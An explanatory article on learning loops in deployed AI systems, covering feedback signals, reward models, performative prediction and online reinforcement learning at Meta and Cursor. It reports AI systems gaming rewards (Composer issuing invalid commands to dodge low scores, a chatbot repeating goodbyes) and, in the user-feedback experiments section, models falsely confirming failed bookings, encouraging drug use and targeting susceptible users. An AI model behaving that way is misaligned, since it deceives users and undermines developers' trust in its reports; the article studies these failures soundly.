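# Learning loops in deployed AI systems: how results change behaviour, and who is responsible

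## What a learning loop is and who takes part in it

A learning loop is the cycle in which an AI system already in use acts, software or people record the results, and the record changes how the system acts next. Recommendation feeds and advertising systems have worked this way for well over a decade, and coding assistants and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) increasingly do too. These loops can make a system more useful within hours, but the system a company tested in March may differ from the one its customers use in April. They raise engineering questions about how to collect results and turn them into sound updates, and legal and moral questions about who is responsible when a learned behaviour does harm.

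### Once round the loop

A coding assistant is a simple, everyday example. When a programmer types half a line, the assistant suggests the rest. The programmer either presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing.

Showing the guess is the action. The next step is to record how it turned out, and that record can be very crude. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the open-source training project RLinf, describes a small change to a coding plug-in called Continue. If the user presses Tab, the plug-in reports "accepted". If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the user edits something else, it reports "not accepted", even if the user had only looked away to answer the phone. Any recorded sign of how an action turned out is a feedback signal, including written corrections, edits that the user later undoes and bugs that surface a month afterwards.

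The developer converts each signal into a numerical reward for training, for example 1 for an accepted suggestion and 0 for the rest. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, so that suggestions like the accepted ones become more likely. The developer saves the result as a checkpoint, a stored version of the weights that it can release, compare with other versions or restore. Once the new checkpoint reaches programmers' editors, the same half-line may produce a different suggestion or none, and programmers' reactions are used in the next round of training. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, completes this loop in 1.5 to 2 hours, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

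The update has changed the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For example, a news website's policy might be to show politics articles to adults and sports articles to teenagers (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016, *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*). A language model's policy isn't written down as a rule like this, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the word for the model being trained. That definition is adequate as long as only the weights change, but the same weights produce different behaviour when the context changes. The context is the text given to the model, including the user's request, any standing instructions and any notes from earlier work. Experience can therefore change future behaviour through either the weights or the context, as Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in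 *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*

### Three things a loop can change

An update to the weights affects everyone who uses the new checkpoint and takes up no room in the context. But it is expensive, and training that helps with one task can make the model worse at another. Comparing the old and new checkpoints shows many small numerical differences but no description of how the model's behaviour has changed.

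Persistent memory consists of notes, instructions or stored examples that an agent carries from one task to the next, without any change to the model's weights. GitHub (2026) gives an example from its coding assistant, Copilot. While reviewing a proposed change, Copilot finds that a version number appears in three files and has to match in all of them. It stores that fact, the three locations and the reason. When a later session starts on the same repository (a project's shared store of code), the software adds the most recent memories to the model's instructions, and the agent is supposed to check the cited lines before relying on a memory. If a newcomer then updates only one of the files, Copilot warns them about the other two.

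A learning loop can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without changing the model's weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a small open model through 109 tasks in four software environments, scoring each task before the agent could learn from it. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time with no learning, 49.4% when its own earlier attempts were replayed in its context, and 51.6% when weight updates were added to the replay. The study used one small model and short runs of related tasks, so it does not establish which method is better in general. Some of the change was for the worse. Agents that worked from past attempts often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, and the weight updates helped restore those steps.

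*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole state of an agent as a pair (θ, M), where θ is the model's weights and M is what persists around the model, such as memories and reusable skills. After each task, an update can change θ, M or both.

That notation leaves out the operating rules, which set thresholds, permissions and the amount of human review. These rules also determine what a system does, and people adjust them in response to results. Jackson and colleagues, citing an outside analysis from 2022, report that GitHub Copilot scored each suggestion with a separate small model and showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Raising that threshold to 30% would mean programmers saw fewer suggestions, even though the model that writes them had not changed.

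Permissions can change in the same way. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users to approve its actions one by one, and they approved 97% of the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company then commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of them, while an automatic check blocked 89%. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default on its individual and team plans.

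Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, uses a different division, separating the model, the context and the "harness", which is the code and fixed instructions that drive every copy of an agent. Many operating rules are part of the harness, but it is still useful to distinguish them from the code because an administrator or a user can often change them with a single setting.

### Loops before language models

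Websites that choose what to show have learned from clicks for years. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes an algorithm for choosing news stories on Yahoo's front page. For each story, the algorithm estimated the chance that a particular visitor would click, added a bonus that was larger when the estimate was less certain, and picked the story with the highest total. The bonus was included because a system learns nothing about stories it never shows. The reward was 1 for a click and 0 for no click. In a replay of more than 33 million recorded events, not a live trial, the method drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored differences between visitors.

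Google's system for predicting clicks on advertisements made many billions of predictions a day and updated quickly as the results came in. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how the updates are calculated. The model predicts a probability *p* that the user will click, and the outcome *y* is 1 for a click or 0 for none. In the simplest version of the method, each weight involved changes in proportion to the error, *p* − *y*, in the direction that reduces it. If the model predicted a 2% chance of a click, a click gives an error of 0.98 in size and shifts the weights noticeably, while no click gives an error of 0.02 and barely moves them. Training a language model on rewards is far more complex, but it also consists of many small adjustments that add up.

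Microsoft turned the idea into a general service. Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop with four steps: explore (sometimes try an action other than the current favourite), log, learn and deploy. On the news site MSN, the approach raised readers' click rate by 26% on average, according to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning*.

Language models adopted learning loops later. The Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, written around the time ChatGPT appeared, reported that most machine-learning services by then collected data from their users' behaviour but trained on it only in occasional batches. Meta had designed its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to improve from what users told it, but it was unclear whether the company had ever switched the updates on.

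### How fast the loop turns, and who closes it

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built to learn at either of two speeds. The slower method stores users' actions and trains on them in batches. The faster method trains on them as they arrive and sends updated weights to the live system every few minutes.

Learning loops for language models are mostly slower. Most providers release a new model every few months, though Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. A hospital that retrains a risk model each January on the previous year's admissions is also running a learning loop, but a very slow one. Memory can be faster than any of these, since an agent can write itself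 a note in the middle of one task and use it in the next task.

A faster loop corrects mistakes sooner and reduces the time the system spends acting on old information. However, it leaves people less time to review updates and notice when one has introduced a mistake.

Loops also differ in how much of the work people do. In some, people read the records, choose which examples to train on, compare the candidate checkpoints and decide whether to release one. In others, software does most of this. It converts signals into rewards, trains the model, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it passes. People still define the reward, choose the tests and decide what counts as a pass.

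Speed and automation often go together, but neither requires the other. The hospital's yearly retraining might run on a timer without anyone looking at the data, while an administrator who reads a report can change an operating rule by hand in a minute.

### Developers, operators and users

The developer builds the model or system, the operator deploys it for its own purposes, and the user interacts with it. The EU's AI Act calls the developer and operator, roughly, the "provider" and "deployer". If a clinic licenses a coding assistant for its technical staff, the company that makes the assistant is the developer, the clinic is the operator and each programmer is a user. The patients whose records the software handles have none of these roles, though they may well be the people harmed.

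A firm or person can hold two roles. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Cursor is an operator in relation to Moonshot, because it used Moonshot's model, and a developer in relation to its own customers, because it trained the model further and runs the loop that keeps changing it. A freelance programmer who pays for a subscription is both operator and user.

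All three parties can influence what the system learns. In March 2026, GitHub switched Copilot's memory on by default for individual subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Those subscribers can turn it off, administrators decide for the members of their organisations, and the owner of a repository can delete individual memories. Copilot creates memories from the work of anyone with permission to change the code, and those memories can then influence sessions started by anyone with permission to read it. One programmer's work can therefore change what a colleague's assistant does, even if neither of them intended to teach it anything.

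Users loosen the operating rules too. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking them to approve individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and they give it more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

Suppose the clinic's assistant learns from accepted and rejected suggestions. Over several weeks, programmers at many companies reject suggestions that contain a long check on whether the person requesting a record is allowed to see it, because the check is tedious and clutters the screen. Training makes the assistant suggest the check less often. A programmer at the clinic then accepts a shorter version without it, and strangers read patients' files.

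Asking who is responsible for the leak can mean four things. The first is who caused it, meaning whose actions, had they been different, would have kept the files safe. This includes many people, among them programmers elsewhere who only wanted to make the screen tidier. The second is who is to blame, which is narrower because blame requires that someone knew of the danger, or should have known, and failed to take reasonable care. The third is who must explain what happened, produce the records and put things right. This duty often comes with a position, so the clinic's director may owe the patients an explanation without having done anything wrong. The fourth is who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate for the harm. Liability often follows fault, but the law can also impose it without fault, and an insurer may pay for a loss it did nothing to cause.

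Arguments about AI and responsibility tend to go in circles when one side is denying blame and the other is demanding an explanation.

Learning makes each of the four harder to settle. With ordinary software, an investigator can often find the faulty line and the person who changed it. A weight update combines signals from thousands of people with the developer's choice of reward, and even the faulty version may be hard to identify. Early in the MSN project, Agarwal and colleagues found the cause of a faulty model only once they could reproduce the system's runs in full. ByteDance's system changed every few minutes, but Liu and colleagues saved a complete copy only once a day, to guard against machine failure. The exact version that made a given recommendation may not have been saved.

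Blame depends on what people could have foreseen, and training can reward behaviour that nobody anticipated. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the low reward. Cursor's engineers had written the rule that made this advantageous, but they had not programmed the behaviour itself. Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" in cases like this, where a learning machine does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

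The party that must answer for a fault may be able to say little about it. The clinic cannot see the training data, and the developer may know nothing about how the clinic reviews its code. Claiming compensation is also difficult, because the claim may depend on whether the fault was in the product when the developer first supplied it or came from what the product learned later. The developer can show that the checkpoint passed its tests, but nobody may have written the version that dropped the permission check, or examined it line by line before it reached the clinic.

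## Collecting feedback and judging what it shows

The clinic's assistant stopped suggesting the permission check because its developer recorded whether programmers accepted each suggestion but not what later happened to patients' files. Every feedback signal leaves something out, so anyone who runs a learning loop needs to know what the signal misses and whether the system's own actions helped produce the evidence it learns from.

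### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | Cost | Delay | Noise | What it fails to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as thumbs and hearts | Almost nothing | Seconds | High, because few people rate and their reasons vary | Errors the user cannot see, and the views of people who stay silent |
| Implicit behaviour, such as accepting, clicking or leaving | Almost nothing | Seconds to minutes | High, because one action can have many causes | Why the user did it |
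| Written corrections | Effort for the user to write and for the developer to interpret | Minutes | Moderate, because users are sometimes wrong | Faults that nobody bothers to correct |
| Verified outcomes, such as a passed test or a confirmed booking | Expensive to set up, then cheap | Seconds to hours | Low | Anything outside the check |
| Late outcomes, such as a bug next month or a repaid loan | Expensive to follow up | Weeks to years | Moderate, because other events intervene | Which earlier action caused the result |

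Search engines and recommendation feeds learned mostly from clicks, but a chat window has little to click on. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) therefore examines mouse movements, which a website can record for large numbers of users, and eye tracking, which few users have so far.

Users' follow-up messages are a richer source of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a complaint, and praise was rare. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used to detect feedback automatically, found only 36% of the messages that contained it, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. A single message can also contain both positive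 and negative feedback, as when a user calls an answer good and then asks the model to carry on from step 17.

Even clear praise can be misleading feedback. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users thanking the model for answering requests it should have refused. Some of these users were encouraging it to break its safety rules. A developer who rewarded every answer that users praised would reward those answers too.

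Written corrections show developers what was wrong with an answer, as well as that something was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a method that uses people's follow-up messages to rewrite unsatisfactory answers, then trains models on the rewrites. The trained models did better than strong alternatives at following instructions and adapting to individual users. Liu, Zhang and Choi tried a similar method, asking a stronger model to use the complaint to write a better answer. Training on the content of the complaints helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

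Verified outcomes are the most trustworthy signal, but only about what was checked, and people easily forget this limit. The clinic's code could have passed every test of whether a patient's record loads correctly and still have shown that record to a stranger, if nobody had written a test for that case.

Developers often care most about outcomes that take a long time to appear, but many loops rely on a quicker measure. Chai Research, a chatbot company, wanted to raise the share of new users who were still sending messages on day 30. Measuring this was expensive, partly because testing a bad model on real users could drive them away, so the company used average conversation length instead. A long conversation can mean that a user is enjoying the chatbot, or that they have to keep repeating a question.

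### Permission to learn from users

Companies usually get permission to use these signals through their terms of service. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that when Meta trained a chatbot on users' reactions, its researchers analysed the conversations "in de-identified form under the platform's Terms of Service". An internal review board judged the risk to users minimal. The paper does not mention asking users separately for permission to train on their reactions.

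Other arrangements make the exchange more obvious. WildChat, one of the collections Liu, Zhang and Choi studied, came from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. GitHub's opt-out system for Copilot's memory falls somewhere in between.

According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones. A user who gives a thumbs-down to complain about one sentence may not expect the whole conversation to be kept longer.

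Terms differ between products and often between personal and business accounts, and companies revise them. An operator should check the current terms and settings before its staff type in anything confidential, and a developer should record which terms applied when it collected each conversation. Neither step addresses people whom users mention but who never accepted the terms, such as the clinic's patients, whose details a programmer could paste into the coding assistant.

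### Training a chatbot on hearts

The Meta study is one of the fullest public accounts of a company training a language model on its users' approval. People using the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The researchers chose hearts because they were easy to interpret, common enough to collect in bulk, and associated with users returning. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both press hearts and return.

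Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart, so most new answers would have no feedback to train on. Han and colleagues solved this with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. It uses the conversation to estimate P[Love], the probability that the latest reply will get a heart. They trained it on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and labelled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, whatever the user had thought of the answer.

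To check the reward model, the researchers used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had trained directly on hearts. They compared the scores with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. The versions differed only in how much P[Love] counted. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from reward models based on expert judgements. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

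| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The smaller gain is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to nearly 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The helpfulness score fell in both versions, but its scale is arbitrary, so the drop is better evidence that answers got worse than of how much worse. The rate of violations on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate version and 12.7% in the aggressive one.

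The trained models were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The models also said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often end a pleasant conversation with one. In a case of reward hacking, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not asked to leave. The reward model's high accuracy at predicting hearts didn't prevent this, because that accuracy was measured on chatbots that had not been trained to raise its score.

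Some developers hope to avoid the problem by dropping the reward model and training on what users actually do. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that tried both approaches. In a live test, training on direct user signals raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for a reward model, and the report argues that real signals are harder to hack. Using them removes the reward model's errors, but leaves any gap between what people watch and what they would later be glad to have watched. The goodbyes came from this kind of gap, since the hearts were real user signals.

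### How more errors can earn more approval

Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Simple arithmetic shows how ratings can even favour the less accurate of two systems.

Suppose a plain chatbot and a warm one each answer 1,000 questions. The plain one gets 50 wrong and the warm one gets 100 wrong. Users notice one error in five, so 10 users of the plain chatbot and 20 users of the warm one know they received a bad answer. One in five of those users presses thumbs-down, which gives the plain chatbot 2 thumbs-down and the warm one 4. The users who noticed no error are satisfied. If 1% of the plain chatbot's satisfied users and 3% of the warm one's press thumbs-up, the plain chatbot gets about 10 thumbs-up and the warm one gets about 29.

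The plain chatbot now has 10 thumbs-up out of 12 ratings (83%), and the warm one has 29 out of 33 (88%). A developer who relied on the ratings would release the warm one, which makes twice as many errors. Eighty of those errors reached people who believed the answer, and two or three of these people probably gave it a thumbs-up.

If every user rated the two chatbots, pressing thumbs-up when satisfied and thumbs-down otherwise, the plain one would score 99% and the warm one 98%. These scores would rank the chatbots correctly but differ by only one point, although their true error rates are five points apart. To measure the full difference, the developer has to check a random sample of answers, including those that nobody complained about.

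The numbers above are invented, but researchers have found a link between warmth and error in experiments. Models trained to sound warmer gave wrong answers more often, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user had stated a belief, according to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

### Outcomes that never arrive

Some evidence is missing because of the system's own decisions. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Hiring software likewise gets results only for the people the employer hired, as *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out.

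A bank might receive 1,000 loan applications, grant 600 and see 570 of those loans repaid. The 95% repayment rate, though high, contains no information about the 400 applicants the bank refused. If the bank's model wrongly treats self-employed people as bad risks and the bank refuses them all, its records will never contain a self-employed borrower who repaid. The bank can retrain the model every month on more data without correcting the mistake.

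The same thing happens when a coding assistant hides suggestions that score below a threshold. Programmers cannot accept suggestions they never see, so the assistant's developer doesn't find out which hidden ones they would have wanted.

The remedy is to deliberately try some of the rejected options, as Yahoo's news algorithm did with stories it was unsure about. The bank could grant loans to 20 randomly chosen applicants out of the 400 it would normally refuse, and use their results to estimate how the whole group would have done. Some of the 20 would default, and the bank would have to accept those losses to get the information. A website can experiment freely because a bad news story wastes only a few seconds of a reader's time, but a parole board cannot release prisoners at random to get better data.

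### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Refusals keep outcomes out of the record, while frequent attention can add them. Police forces have used software that predicts crime from past records, sends officers to the places with the highest predictions and adds whatever they find to the records. Ensign and colleagues built a simplified model of this process that can be solved exactly.

One officer covers two districts. An urn holds a ball for each past crime on record, with a different colour for each district. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district, so a district with 60% of the records gets 60% of the patrols. If the officer finds a crime that day, they add another ball of the same colour.

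If both districts have the same crime rate, each district's share of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. If patrols should be in proportion to crime, B should get about 52% of them. In the model, B ends up with all of them. Let *p* be B's share of the balls. The chance that the next ball added belongs to B is

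0.11*p* / (0.11*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)).

As long as both districts have some balls, the probability that the next ball is B's is larger than *p*. It is 52.4% when *p* is 50%, and 54.8% when *p* has reached 52.4%. More patrols in B produce more records there, which bring B still more patrols, so the small real difference compounds until A gets no patrols.

Developers can correct for this by discarding records from each district in proportion to how often the officer patrols it. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and both have a crime rate of 10%. The officer records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 9 from each, which correctly shows equal rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, the remaining records are in the ratio 10 to 11 on average, however the patrols are divided. Developers can also keep every record but give less weight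 to those from heavily patrolled places. Both methods require a log of how likely the system was to choose each action, so a developer who saved only the results can't apply either one afterwards.

The researchers also ran a simulation with crime data from Oakland, California. Of the two districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected model moved towards sending it 100%, while the corrected one moved towards the right share. Adding crimes reported by residents, which come in regardless of where the patrols are, reduced the error but didn't remove it. The correction also helped when applied to the input data for PredPol, a commercial prediction system, although the results remained noisy.

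All of this assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. If officers stop more people in one district for the same behaviour, the correction will preserve that bias, because it adjusts only for how often officers were there. The EU's AI Act requires developers to address feedback loops of this kind in high-risk systems that keep learning.

### Predictions that change what they predict

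The patrol model distorts the records but does not change the crime rates. In other cases, a prediction changes the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate when it expects a borrower to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Suppose 10 of every 100 borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and the bank charges more when it predicts more defaults. Each default it predicts raises interest enough to cause another 0.5 defaults on average, so actual defaults average 10 + 0.5 × the last prediction. The bank first predicts 10 defaults, and 15 borrowers default. It retrains on that result and predicts 15, and an average of 17.5 default. The next predictions are 17.5, 18.75 and so on, with the distance to 20 halving each time. A prediction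 of 20 would match the outcome, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining would not change it. The researchers call such a prediction performatively stable.

Repeated retraining doesn't always make predictions settle. If 10 borrowers would default anyway and each predicted default caused another 1.2, successive predictions would be 10, 22 and 36.4, and they would keep rising. Predictions can also swing back and forth. If a forecast of a ten-minute traffic delay sends every driver to another road, the delay disappears, the next forecast is zero, and everyone returns to the first road.

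Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires ε to be below 1. There, ε is 0.5, and the distance to 20 shrinks by the same factor each time.

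*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, repeats the warning that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the assumptions fails. Large neural networks do not meet the curvature requirement, so the theorem does not assure a developer that retraining a language model will settle. However, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems.

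A stable result can still be a bad one. At 20 the bank's forecasts are exactly right on average, so the bank will see no sign of a problem in its records. Yet twice as many borrowers default as would at the lowest rate, and the bank's own predictions caused the extra defaults.

A stable model does not always have the lowest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin that becomes more biased towards heads when the model predicts a higher chance of heads. In one version of the example, the stable model predicts heads 62.5% of the time and is exactly right. A model that predicts 66.7% raises the true figure to only 63.3%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.2333 against 0.2344, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A developer who searched for the lowest error in live use would therefore choose a model that overstates the chance of heads. Perdomo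 and colleagues also prove that the stable model and the one with the lowest error are close together when the loss is well behaved and predictions have only a weak effect on outcomes.

### Learning to influence the people who rate

Chatbots can influence the people who rate them, and training on ratings rewards any influence that improves the rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such influence could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

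The researchers used four settings. In one, simulated users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. In another, they asked an assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. In the other two, they sought advice on whether to try something harmful and asked questions about politics. In each round, the users rated their conversations with the model thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones before the next round.

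Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant told users that their failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use in people who wanted to hear that it was fine.

Real users probably wouldn't all reward such answers, so the researchers made a few users susceptible and had the rest prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate answers. A developer who looked at average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong. The model also showed no difference from the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

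The team's remedies were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to change the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking.

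These experiments are now two years old and involved no real users, and the researchers call their harmful-advice setting unrealistic. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, later trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights in three of the four settings, with half of the simulated users susceptible. Larger models exploited susceptible users much less in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

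The researchers traced the reversal by changing the advice setting one step at a time. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The correlations came close to those in the therapy setting only when the researchers also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at detecting when someone wants approval. Most standard safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful, and neither did the models' behaviour before training. Scores on a sycophancy test predicted this strongly in the advice setting, but not in the therapy setting.

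Their method may also have offered some protection, because it compared several answers to the same prompt and so could reinforce only what the model already tended to write. Williams and colleagues instead selected extreme examples from a large pool, which makes a rare harmful answer more likely to enter training. All these models are much smaller than those leading companies now deploy.

Evidence from real users has also started to appear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that users trusted sycophantic models more. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Position* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawals as a sign that training for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests.

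Sharma and colleagues searched more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. But the share was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements in ways that did not reflect their own values. Many of these users said in the conversation that they regretted it, but a rating cannot reflect regret that a user feels only later.

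This doesn't prove that the risky answers caused the higher ratings. People choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky answers, they generated up to 32 answers and used the reward model to select one. The selected answers were risky about as often as answers picked at random, so the reward model didn't add to the problem, as training on raw thumbs-up ratings might, but it didn't do much to reduce it either.

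## Updating a model's weights from live use

A developer who has turned feedback into rewards still has to work out how to use them to change a language model's billions of weights. Cursor has publicly described how it trains its autocomplete model, Tab, and its coding agent, Composer, on live use. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*), and the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

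### The policy-gradient update

Cursor uses a policy gradient, which is a form of trial and error. The model chooses its actions partly at random, so it tries different things in similar situations. Training then makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low rewards less likely. In the notation of ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a case study of Tab, the rule is

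∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)].

Here θ is the weights and J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with them. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action. ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many situations and actions. For each recorded action, training finds the change that would make the action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results. A reward of 0.75 pushes the weights towards making the action more likely, a reward of −0.25 pushes them a third as hard in the other direction, and a reward of 0 has no effect.

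The average has to be taken over on-policy data, meaning actions chosen by the version being trained. Suppose the old version suggested X nine times in ten and Y once in ten, and an update has made them equally likely. The old records still contain nine Xs for every Y, so their average reflects the old version's behaviour. The developer could give the Ys more weight, much as the police model corrected for uneven patrols, but when two versions differ a lot, a few records can dominate the result. If the new version makes a suggestion that the old one never made, there is no record to reweight.

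Old data can also push a useful change too far. If the old version asked too few questions, training on its records will push the model towards asking more, and repeating that training can make it ask too many. Jackson and colleagues give this overshooting as a reason to collect fresh data for each update.

### Teaching Tab when to stay silent

Sometimes it is impossible to predict what a programmer will type next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. Cursor wanted Tab itself to make no suggestion in these cases, without a separate filter like GitHub Copilot's.

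In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A developer who wanted a 40% threshold could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on Tab's ability to jump to other places in the code.

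Tab's threshold is spread through its weights, so Cursor has to change the rewards and retrain the model to move it. If the threshold were set in a separate filter, an engineer could look it up and change it in a minute.

Each update needs a large batch of data because the reward varies from one showing to the next. Suppose a suggestion has a 30% chance of acceptance. With the same rewards of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 otherwise, showing it is just worthwhile, with an average reward of 0.05. If Tab shows it ten times, there is a 38% chance that programmers accept it at most twice, which makes the average negative and trains the model to show it less often. With 1,000 showings, the chance of training the model in the wrong direction is below one in 1,000. Real training is harder, since two programmers are rarely in exactly the same situation.

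Another disadvantage of live use is that a user normally sees only one answer, whereas in a simulation the developer can have a model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts. When RLinf copied Tab's loop, it had to give up a training method that relies on such comparisons.

Tab's scale helps to make up for this. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, which at a steady rate would be 25 to 33 million in each cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, though not all of them lead to a suggestion. In September 2025 Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate.

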